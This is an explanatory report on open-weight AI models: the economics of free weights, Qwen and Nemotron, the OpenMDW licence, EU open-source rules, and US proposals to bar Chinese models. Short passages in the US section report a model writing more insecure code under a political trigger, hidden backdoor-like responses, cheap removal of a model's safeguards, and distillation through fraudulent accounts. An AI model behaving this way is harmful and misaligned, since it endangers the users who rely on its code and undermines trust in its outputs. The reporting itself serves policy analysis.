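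The type of business and which revenue counts can matter more than the size of the threshold. An online shop with $30 million in sales that adds a shopping assistant needs no permission for any of the Qwen models, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It probably needs permission for M3, because the shop itself is the product that uses the model. A large cloud company that builds a translation tool earning $1 million a year needs an agreement for K3 or Qwen3.8-Max because it also hosts models, but M3 requires only a notice and a credit. A start-up with a code editor and $1 million in revenue needs permission only for Flash-Next and M2.7.

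### How widely developers use Qwen

According to eWeek, Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, which have been downloaded over 3 billion times and have led to more than 300,000 derivative models. These totals cover both Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's own download site.

Hugging Face's figures are lower but still put Qwen ahead of other families. In a spring 2026 review, it counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, more than from Google's and Meta's models combined. The count exceeds 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. In a November 2025 study of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads, Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers had overtaken American companies in the year to August 2025, with about 17% of downloads compared with 16%, largely because of Qwen and DeepSeek.

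As with Gemma, downloads are a poor measure of use. A company whose test servers fetch a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while one that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. People who use Qwen through an API are not counted. Counts for a single page also miss copies elsewhere. On 2 September the official page for GLM-5.3 showed 94,403 downloads, according to noze, and Unsloth's compressed versions had another 74,544. GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348, probably partly because it is smaller, as well as because its licence is freer.

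Derivative counts mix very different kinds of work. GLM-5.3's model card later listed 40 derivatives, of which 37 were compressed copies and three were fine-tuned models. The proportion will differ for a small model that people can afford to train, but a count of 300,000 Qwen derivatives could still include many that add nothing new. The count also leaves out companies' private fine-tuned models, which may be the most valuable.

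### Do the free models bring in revenue?

RedMonk thinks Alibaba and Google have developed models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft partly to win business for their clouds. That is plausible, since a developer who has learned to use the 27-billion-parameter model can reuse some of that knowledge with Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's accounts are consistent with this but do not prove it. In the quarter to September 2025, its cloud revenue rose 34% from a year earlier, and revenue from AI products more than doubled for the ninth quarter in a row. The accounts did not show how many customers had started with free weights. Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 40% in the same quarter without an open model family as popular as Qwen, so strong demand for AI could also explain Alibaba's growth.

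A model can be widely used without earning its developer income. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen models and has paid Alibaba nothing for them. Alibaba may not need to recover the cost of the weights, because it has other profitable businesses and, as RedMonk notes, China subsidises its AI developers, including through an $8 billion investment fund.

Alibaba's customer records would provide better evidence. The company could count how many new cloud customers bring a fine-tuned Qwen model, or compare sign-ups between regions where developers had adopted the free models and regions where they had not. Alibaba's decisions in November suggest that it expects small open models to bring in more than they cost, and that it did not expect the same of Qwen4-Max.

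## NVIDIA: free weights as a way to sell chips

Alibaba's free models can bring customers to its cloud. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, has a more direct reason to give models away, because every user of a model needs chips.

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, such as printers and ink. If one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company that sells ink may therefore profit from giving away printers, if the profit on the extra ink exceeds the cost of the printers.

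### How many chips a free model has to sell

In an invented example, a chipmaker spends $1 billion developing a model and gives away the weights. It keeps 75 cents of every dollar of chip sales after paying to make the chips. The model pays for itself only if it adds $1.33 billion in sales:

**extra sales needed = cost of the model ÷ profit margin on chips**

At a margin of 50%, the company would need $2 billion in extra sales, and at 20%, $5 billion.

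Only chip sales that would not have happened without the free model help recover its cost. Suppose customers buy $3 billion worth of chips to run the model, but would have spent $2 billion of that on chips to run other models. The company earns $750 million on the extra $1 billion, which is $250 million less than it spent on the model.

Market share matters too, since people who download the model can run it on anyone's chips. If the model raises total spending on AI chips by $1.6 billion, a company with 90% of the market and a 75% margin would earn $1.08 billion from the increase, enough to make the release profitable. A company with 10% of the market would earn $120 million at the same margin and take a large loss on the release.

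### Nemotron

Nemotron is NVIDIA's main family of language models. In March 2026 Wired reported, citing a financial filing and interviews with executives, that NVIDIA would spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, an average of $5.2 billion a year. NVIDIA earns a margin of roughly 75%, so it would need $6.9 billion a year in extra sales to cover that spending, or about 3% of its $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026.

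RedMonk gives the same explanation, that NVIDIA wants to sell as much hardware as possible and can pay for Nemotron out of its margins if the models help. Whether they add 3% to sales is hard to check because NVIDIA's accounts do not separate chip sales due to Nemotron from the rest.

NVIDIA's executives told Wired that a healthy supply of open models was in the company's interest, and that training large models tests its chips, storage and networks. NVIDIA trained the larger Nemotron 3 models in a four-bit number format that its recent chips process directly, so the models should run especially well on its hardware.

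Other developers' free models also increase demand for NVIDIA's chips, at no cost to NVIDIA. But Meta kept its best model closed in 2026, and a Chinese developer could design its next model around Huawei's chips. American restrictions on Chinese models, which NVIDIA has lobbied against, could also reduce the supply of free models. The largest closed developers depend on NVIDIA less than smaller companies do. Google runs Gemini on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as NVIDIA's. Companies running open-weight models rarely have those alternatives, so NVIDIA gains if AI use spreads across many of them.

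### Developers without chips to sell

NVIDIA also invests in other companies that build open models. In October 2025 it led a $2 billion funding round for Reflection AI, a start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers. Reflection released its first open-weight model a year later.

Some of the money in a deal like this can return to the investor. Suppose a chipmaker puts $500 million into a start-up, which spends $300 million of it on the chipmaker's products. At a 75% margin the chipmaker earns $225 million on those sales, so its stake has really cost it $275 million. (These figures are invented too, and the saving is smaller if the start-up would have bought some of the chips with other investors' money.)

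Reflection has no such second product. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, told TechCrunch in 2025 that the company would earn money from large companies building on its models and from governments that want AI systems under their own control. If a start-up has a 20% profit margin on this work, it needs $5 billion in sales to recover the cost of a $1 billion model, and other firms can offer the same services with the same weights. RedMonk considers the economics of open-weight start-ups even more uncertain than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which can at least keep their models scarce.

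A start-up may also publish weights in the hope of benefiting later. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face and models' documentation to study why developers publish as much as they do. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest of the incentive to what a model's owner learns from outside developers' adaptations, which helps it improve the next version and attract more users.

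That conclusion depends heavily on the method. Jamison and Yu assume that developers chose the level of openness that paid best, set the costs to match those choices, and then work out how large the future benefits must be. If a developer opened its model for a reason they don't model, such as prestige or government funding, the calculation could include that as a future benefit. Even if they are right, a start-up has to stay in business until the next version to receive those benefits.

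OpenAI's gpt-oss is a different case because OpenAI sells models. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed, and released two gpt-oss models in August 2025. By OpenAI's account, the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, which customers were then paying to use, so OpenAI was giving away a substitute for its own product rather than a complement to it.

OpenAI probably lost little by giving away the gpt-oss models. They handle only text, and OpenAI recommended its paid API to developers who wanted images or built-in tools. Two days after releasing them, it launched GPT-5, which was better than either. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. A company that gives away a model weaker than its best can gain goodwill, and keep some developers from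 adopting a competitor's free model, without losing its most important sales.

### A licence written for models

If NVIDIA gives models away to sell more chips, every restriction on their use works against that goal. Its earlier model licence ended the rights of anyone who removed a model's safety guardrails without adding similar ones. On 28 May 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would release future Nemotron models, and three other model families for uses such as robotics and quantum computing, under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence ("Open Model, Data and Weights").

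NVIDIA is by far the largest user of the OpenMDW licence. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models under OpenMDW by the end of August, 30 of them from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's older models did not switch to it automatically.

The licence is less than a page long. It covers "Model Materials", meaning the model's architecture and weights and any data, documentation and software that the developer supplies with them. People may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", under any copyright, patent, database or trade-secret rights in them. Anyone who passes the materials on has to include the licence and keep the existing notices. The licence places no conditions on how people use the model's outputs. It offers no warranty, and users are responsible for clearing any third-party rights in the materials.

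*For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a submission on behalf of the Linux Foundation, explains why the foundation thought software licences were a poor fit for AI models. A model release contains several kinds of material, and different laws may protect each. The MIT licence does not mention patents or databases, and neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 deals with outputs, which many commercial AI providers restrict. University researchers also told the foundation that they struggled to work out which licence to use for which part. The foundation's AI group, LF AI & Data, had been recommending a software licence for the code, a data licence for the weights and datasets, and a Creative Commons licence for the documentation.

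DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have all released models under MIT or Apache 2.0, so the older licences work well enough for many developers. OpenMDW's main advantage is certainty. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, but OpenMDW's permission lists every relevant right, so users don't need to know which one applies.

### What ends the permission

People lose their rights under OpenMDW-1.1 if they sue anyone on the ground that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a similar lawsuit against them. In version 1.0, from 2025, this clause covered only patent suits, as Apache 2.0's does. The foundation added copyright after hearing from companies' lawyers.

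That addition helps developers who trained on other people's work without asking. Authors have sued NVIDIA and other companies for allegedly training on pirated books.

It also became the main obstacle when the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence on 13 August 2026. On the initiative's public mailing list for licence reviews, open-source lawyer Richard Fontana described a programmer who finds that a model reproduces their code. If the programmer sues, they could lose the right to use both the model and the software that came with it. Fontana could not think of any approved licence that did this.

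Dolan answered with an example, a licence from the library organisation OCLC that the initiative had approved with what Dolan considered a comparable clause.

The clause's scope is unclear. A claim that the weights contain copied code would trigger it, but a claim about one infringing output might not, because the clause mentions only infringement by the materials, whether "directly or indirectly".

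The foundation argued that the critics were really asking for new rules on copyright lawsuits, and that the initiative should adopt those rules for future licences instead of applying them to this one. Fontana replied that, under the initiative's policy, approving one licence does not oblige it to approve a similar one. According to a message that Dolan quoted, Fontana also opposed any special leniency for AI because people could use OpenMDW for ordinary software too.

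The review was still under way in September. RedMonk counted more than 90 messages and thought the objections might cause the application to fail. Many companies let staff use software under approved licences without asking a lawyer. If the application were refused, OpenMDW would not qualify, though people could still use Nemotron. A rewritten licence would not help existing users because models keep the licence they came with, as the foundation pointed out in a later *For Approval* message.

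### How much an open-source developer has to publish

Approval of OpenMDW would not make Nemotron open source AI. The initiative adopted a separate definition for AI systems in October 2024, and McCoy Smith noted during the review that it judges AI licences by both definitions. A company can release weights alone under OpenMDW, which covers whatever the developer chooses to supply, but the AI definition also requires the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it.

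The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to describe their training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, according to Antipov (2026), in *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ*, a Russian article on how AI companies use the word "open". The initiative accepts a description because copyright or contracts can prevent a developer from publishing the data itself. When it tested models against a draft of the definition, Ai2's Olmo and a few others passed, while Llama 2 failed. NVIDIA comes closer to meeting the definition than most large developers, since it publishes much of Nemotron's training data and the methods it used.

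Some free-software advocates think the definition is too lenient. Programmers can rebuild a program exactly from its source code, but nobody can rebuild a model from a description of its training data. They argue that "open source" loses its usual meaning if developers are allowed to withhold that data.

Other people find it too strict. Meta, which calls Llama open source, said in 2024 that no single definition existed and that older ones did not fit today's models. Developers also keep their data private because a detailed account would show competitors how to build a similar model and give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. A firm that only wants to run and fine-tune a model is better off with a rule that accepts weights than with one that drives developers to publish nothing.

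A more exact label would avoid part of the argument. Antipov reports that G7 ministers agreed in May 2026 to treat openness as a spectrum. Their principles list weights, the code for running the model, training code, training data and restrictions on use separately, and discourage calling a model just "open" when a more precise term is available.

### What the label is worth in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties but not the other two.

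The act's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's. The licence must let people obtain, use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but not the training code or data. DeepSeek's R1 could therefore count as open source under the act while failing the initiative's definition. The licence also doesn't need the initiative's approval to qualify under the act. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* presents OpenMDW as fully in line with the act's wording.

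The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that set user limits like Llama's, ban commercial use, or require a separate licence for certain commercial uses. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max probably fail on the last ground, even though most companies can use them for free. The guidelines do allow licences to require credit to the developer.

Charging for access also disqualifies a model, for example if a company gives it to researchers for free but makes businesses pay, or supplies it only with a paid support contract. But a developer can sell optional support or a better version if people can still use the free one fully without paying. DeepSeek can probably sell API access to a model while offering the same weights under the MIT licence. NVIDIA's chip sales should not count as payment for Nemotron, because people can download it without buying anything and run it on other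 hardware. A licence that allowed Nemotron to run only on NVIDIA chips would be harder to defend.

Models that pose a "systemic risk" get no exemption, whatever their licence, and the act presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Kimi K2.5, a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, reaches that threshold after about 30 trillion training tokens, and one that uses 104 billion, such as Kimi K3, after about 16 trillion.

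### When a stricter definition makes developers close

Lawmakers who reward openness have to decide how much of it to require. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies that choice with a game between two companies. One, the generalist, has built a general-purpose model, and the other, the specialist, may adapt it for a particular field. A regulator first sets the openness threshold a model must meet to count as open source, and the penalty for a model below it, which is the cost of the legal duties that then apply.

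The companies then bargain over how to split the revenue from the adapted model. The generalist chooses an openness level between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Openness makes improvement cheaper, but the specialist has to pay to run the model. The generalist saves on hosting but spends more on preparing the release. It also gives up licence fees in return for a better reputation.

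Qiu and colleagues derive the penalty at which the generalist is indifferent between meeting the threshold and staying closed:

**p = θ × [α₀ + α₁ × (δ − ε − c)]**

Here *p* is the penalty and θ the threshold. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist's work and α₁ after it. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its gain in reputation from an open one is ε, and *c* is the cost of hosting. A lower penalty leaves the model closed. Under the formula, a regulator who raises the threshold also has to raise the penalty, and better models need higher penalties because their owners have more to lose by opening them.

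In an invented example that leaves out the specialist's improvements, openness runs from 0 to 100. A developer earns $50 million from a closed model, and every 10 points of openness cost it $14 million.

| Threshold | Penalty | Profit if it meets the threshold | Profit if it stays closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $35 million | $22 million | $15 million | Opens to 20 |
| 30 | $35 million | $8 million | $15 million | Stays closed |
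| 30 | $45 million | $8 million | $5 million | Opens to 30 |
| 40 | $60 million | −$6 million | −$10 million | Withdraws the model |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 without changing the penalty makes the model less open, and the developer pays $35 million for duties it would otherwise have avoided. If both the threshold and the penalty are high, nobody gets the model.

The results also depend on how good the model is. A well-chosen rule can benefit both companies when the model is weak, because the specialist improves the model a great deal and the two have more revenue to share. The owner of a strong model can already sell it as it is. A rule can still push the owner to open it, but the specialist then gains at the owner's expense.

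The game has only one generalist, so it leaves out the competition that has driven much of the actual opening of models. It also omits the safety risks of publishing strong models and reduces openness to a single number, although a developer may publish its weights and hide its data, or do the reverse.

For NVIDIA, the game's most important omission is a second product to sell. An open developer in the game gains only reputation and lower hosting costs. If every 10 points of openness also brought the developer in the table $20 million in profit from chips, it would gain a net $6 million from each step and open the model completely, even with no penalty. A developer with nothing else to sell would still need an outside incentive. The AI Act provides only a weak one, since its exemption saves some paperwork, but none for a model above 10²⁵ operations.

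## The United States: proposals to bar Chinese weights

In July 2026, American officials threatened to penalise Chinese developers and reportedly considered banning their open-weight models. NVIDIA, which sells chips to anyone who runs a free model, whichever country the model comes from, led the opposition. There was still no general ban on private use in early December. Congress and federal agencies have instead restricted what the government may use, and pending bills would extend those limits to its software suppliers.

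### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July. Four days later Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, though officials soon distanced themselves from the story. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine leading Chinese models for signs of theft from American companies and that "we have the ability to sanction them", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In a post on X that week, he also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist.

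Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to train K3, which Moonshot denied. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as planned, and developers in the United States could download them like everyone else (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

The government had published no specific evidence for the accusations by 24 July, according to Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Weeks later, RedMonk still called the accusations unsubstantiated.

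The available evidence came from American developers. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed 3.4 million of those to Moonshot. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI and Google had published similar findings, also based on activity on their own services. Such records can show that someone collected outputs in bulk, but not what Moonshot used to train K3. Anthropic's figures also predated K3 by five months.

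Proof would probably require Moonshot's training data, which is private. A resemblance between K3 and Claude is weaker evidence, because the web already contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. But the copied text need not be extensive, since DeepSeek fine-tuned its six smaller R1 models on only about 800,000 examples.

In their November report, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders cannot fully check the basis for its findings.

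Even if an American developer could prove distillation, it might not win a copyright case. RedMonk notes that developers usually object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service instead. Developers can also make distillation harder. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that exposed Claude's reasoning, and began limiting or banning suspicious accounts. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, according to Anthropic, these measures cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. The measures also cost Anthropic some revenue and can disrupt honest customers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

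### Who opposed a ban

A trade association of small start-ups argued against a ban within two days of the officials' threats, according to RedMonk. Two days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions on open models. Its signatories included Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the start-up investor Y Combinator, and numbered 235 by the end of the week.

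Most of the signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Start-ups use cheap models to build products, Dell sells the servers that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Mistral competes with Moonshot, but it also publishes weights, and American limits on foreign models could apply to its own.

Huang told Axios that good open models should be used, and that restricting them in the name of security could leave the United States more vulnerable. Caixin reports that he also rejected the idea that downloading a Chinese model creates a "backdoor", because companies can customise the model and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can access.

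OpenAI and Google signed a day after the letter appeared. Both lose sales to cheap Chinese models and had complained about distillation, but they also publish open-weight models. Google also earns money from hosting other developers' models on its cloud, and by late August it was in talks with Moonshot about K3.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Amodei wanted tighter control of chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic would also have to pass the tests, but the other two measures would mainly slow its Chinese competitors.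 These proposals fit both Anthropic's safety concerns and its commercial interests, so it is hard to tell from them which matters more to the company.

### What each legal tool would do

The Entity List restricts what companies may send to a listed firm. Stan (2026) explains in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American supplier needs a licence, which is hard to get, before it can sell such a firm controlled goods or technology. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Zhipu has kept publishing weights, and American companies such as Hugging Face download and use them. SiliconANGLE therefore overstated the effect when it wrote that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively have banned American companies from using their models without a licence.

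Treasury's blocking sanctions go further, freezing a company's property in the United States and forbidding Americans to do business with it. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Amazon would have to stop sharing revenue from K3 with it, and American customers would have to stop using Moonshot's API.

The effect of sanctions on weights that people have already downloaded is less clear. Sanctions usually rest on a 1977 emergency-powers law, which does not let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok in 2020, but no court has decided whether it covers weights. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction certain unchangeable programs in the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. DeepSeek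 could not easily stop people using its MIT-licensed weights either, although it may own a copyright in them. Moonshot keeps more control through K3's licence, so Treasury would have a stronger case that the company still has a property interest in hosts' copies.

A procurement ban applies to the government as a customer. An agency has to remove the model from its systems, and a supplier may have to stop using it in products for that agency. The ban does not otherwise restrict the agency or the supplier, and it does not restrict anyone else.

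Only a ban on private use would directly require ordinary companies to stop using Chinese weights. The nearest precedent is Commerce's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. That ban stopped Kaspersky from selling or updating its programs in the United States but did not penalise customers who kept using them. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a weights file keeps working, so a similar ban on Kimi would leave existing users largely unaffected unless it also prohibited use.

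The table shows the likely effects on three kinds of user.

| Tool | Someone who has the file | Host | Maker of a derivative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Can keep using it | Can keep selling access, but may need a licence to share technology with the developer | Can sell the new model, but may need a licence to send technical improvements back |
| Blocking sanctions | Unclear, with more risk if the developer keeps rights over the copy | Must stop paying or working with the developer | Must end any contract with the developer; right to use the base model unclear |
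| Procurement ban | Affected only in government work | Cannot supply the model to the agencies covered | May lose the agencies covered as customers |
| Ban on private use | Must stop, if the ban covers existing copies | Must withdraw the model | Must rebuild on another base, if the ban covers derivatives |

In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to Commerce's Entity List on security grounds. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan reported in June 2026, citing Reuters. Zhou found that Commerce had not used the list against a developer for distillation by mid-October, and there is no public sign that it has done so since. Zhipu and Huawei, which also publishes models, were on the list before the dispute over K3.

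### Existing limits and pending bills

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to exclude covered foreign AI from its systems and remove any already there, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The act also bans DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants to extend the ban to AI from all foreign adversaries.

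The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would do much the same for AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced it on 1 October 2026. The bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying these models and require them to remove any they already have. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules, which would include limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

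The bill also covers software that relies on a restricted model. Suppose a company uses Qwen to summarise documents in a program it sells to both banks and federal agencies. It could keep selling the program to banks, but to keep its federal customers it would have to replace Qwen, at least in a separate government version. If a second version costs more than federal sales bring in, the company will either leave the federal market or drop Qwen for everyone. Zhou expects some firms to drop the Chinese models they use for all customers, which goes well beyond what the bill would require.

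Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would apply only to the Pentagon. It would require the Pentagon to issue binding guidance against buying, deploying or using models from ten developers, or derivatives of those models. The developers are DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi.

Neither proposal was law in mid-October, according to Zhou, and there is no public sign that either had passed by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House has its own version, and the two chambers must agree on a single text. They often do so in December, so section 1651 may move faster than the FIREWALL Act.

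A third bill, H.R. 8283, targets distillation itself. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would create a public list of foreign organisations that extract capabilities from closed American models and make those organisations eligible for the Entity List and sanctions. A House committee approved the bill in April, and Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists a vote of the full House as the next step.

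### What counts as a derivative

According to Zhou's summary, section 1651 counts a model as a derivative if its weights, parameters or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization (compression) or merging.

The Pentagon clearly could not use NVIDIA's quantized version of Kimi K3, because it is made from Moonshot's weights. The same applies to Perplexity's uncensored version of R1, even though Perplexity removed some of the behaviour that worries American officials.

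Cursor's Composer 2 is harder to classify because it started from Kimi K2.5's weights, but Cursor did most of the computing used to train it. A test based on the amount of computing might exempt the model, while one based on where the weights came from would not. The definition also leaves open whether Cursor's long additional training counts as fine-tuning.

Including distillation widens the rule the most, because the rule can then cover a model that contains no Chinese weights. NVIDIA, an American company, built its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models from Meta's Llama and trained them partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so the Pentagon might have to treat them as Chinese derivatives. That would depend on how officials interpret the word "substantially". If 1% of a model's training examples came from R1, the developer could call that minor, but an official could disagree if the model learned to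 reason from those examples.

Suppliers could comply only if they knew where their models came from, and many don't know. A contractor may download a merged model whose maker didn't list the models it was built from. The House committees' recommendations include the heading "Know What Is Running". Accurate records of base models and training data would help, but companies that want federal contracts would also have a reason to leave out entries that could hurt their chances.

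### A Chinese service and a Chinese file

Text that an employee types into DeepSeek's app goes to DeepSeek's servers. In 2025 the House Select Committee called the company's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop. When Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, however, Alibaba receives no data.

The House investigation covered use of both the DeepSeek app and the model's weights, and rules that simply ban "DeepSeek" treat the two alike. An agency worried about leaks can remove most of the danger by banning the app, but a ban on the weights has to be justified by how the model behaves.

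There is some evidence for one. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights itself and found serious flaws in 19% of the code the model wrote. When the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of political training, but it was in the weights, so hosting the model in Virginia would not remove it. Huang's sandbox can stop a model from sending data abroad, but it would not solve this problem either, because programmers take the code out of the sandbox to use it.

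Companies can test for such faults, fine-tune some of them away, and use the model only where mistakes are easy to catch. A hidden response to a rare phrase is much harder to find because nobody can try every possible prompt. That risk exists with any developer's weights, but an agency that handles secrets has good reason to worry more about a developer under the authority of a foreign rival.

Attackers can also use the models, which is a more immediate danger. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The House committees say that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial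 institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A ban on American use would do almost nothing to slow the spread of hacking ability, since a criminal abroad would ignore it. That spread depends on whether developers publish weights like K3's at all. A ban could also hurt defenders, who would lose models that are willing to analyse an attack. American access to K3 is mainly a question of dependence and trust.

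### Higher costs and protected developers

American companies use Chinese weights because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise, as the House committees acknowledge. It is uncertain how widely they are used. Chinese models process about half of the tokens on OpenRouter, but adoption among ordinary businesses is much lower.

The extra cost to affected companies could be large. RedMonk put K3 at roughly half the cost of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third of the cost of Fable 5. A firm that spends $1 million a year on K3 would pay about $2 million for the same work on Opus 4.8, or $3 million on Fable 5. It could limit the increase by moving to an American open-weight model, but according to Raschka's December figures, the best of these were behind the closed models by almost twice as much time as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

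Nagle and Yue estimate that doing without any open models would have cost users up to $1.23 billion a year in 2025, which is a rough guide to what a ban could cost. The cost of a ban on Chinese models alone could be lower, because the American ones would remain, or higher, because companies use Chinese models far more now than they did then. Prices could also rise for firms that have never used a Chinese model, because American developers would face less competition.

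Those developers would gain from a ban. The Edge Singapore notes that nearly free Chinese weights take away revenue that American companies need to pay for data centres and staff. A ban might also give American open-weight start-ups such as Reflection AI time to grow. Reflection's first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to Zhou, so it too could profit from a ban. It campaigned against one, probably because it expects to earn more by selling chips to customers who run Chinese models.

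But a ban would protect OpenAI and Anthropic as much as it would Reflection, and it would not give those two companies a reason to publish their best weights. Public money for training, or federal contracts reserved for American open models, would more directly encourage companies to release open models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees also put building an American alternative first in their recommendations.

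The committees argue for acting early by pointing to Huawei. American carriers bought its cheap network equipment despite a warning from Congress in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing. A carrier needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while a company can keep running weights it has downloaded, and DoorDash could quickly replace most of its Chinese models. The committees' argument is stronger for future versions. A Chinese developer can tighten its next licence, or the Chinese government can block the next model's release abroad. A customer that has built its products around Qwen would then have to switch models or fall behind.

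### Enforcement after the download

By the time a ban took effect, thousands of people would already have the files. The government could order Hugging Face to remove K3, but copies would remain on foreign sites and private drives. RedMonk also describes the release of open weights as irreversible.

A ban would still affect use of the largest models, such as K3, because few people have the machines to run them and most American users rely on a hosting company. Amazon, Fireworks and Modal are easy to identify and would almost certainly obey. A ban could end most American use of K3 within weeks, even though the weights would remain available.

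By contrast, a company can run the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a good home computer, where nobody outside the company can examine it. Large firms would probably comply with a ban anyway, since one disgruntled employee could report them. Small firms and individuals would face little risk of discovery.

Some users who lost their American host would turn to one abroad. Alibaba's and Huawei's computing platforms can already run K3, according to Feng. If a ban led an American programmer to send code to a server in China, the programmer would have switched from a model running in the United States to a foreign service that can read everything the programmer sends.

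## China and the United States: export controls on weights

An export control limits what a developer may send abroad, while the American proposals against Chinese weights would limit what people in the United States may use. The United States adopted an export control on weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. China proposed its own in October 2026.

### The American rule of January 2025

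The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips. It also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for Kimi K2.5, that much training would cost about $139 million.

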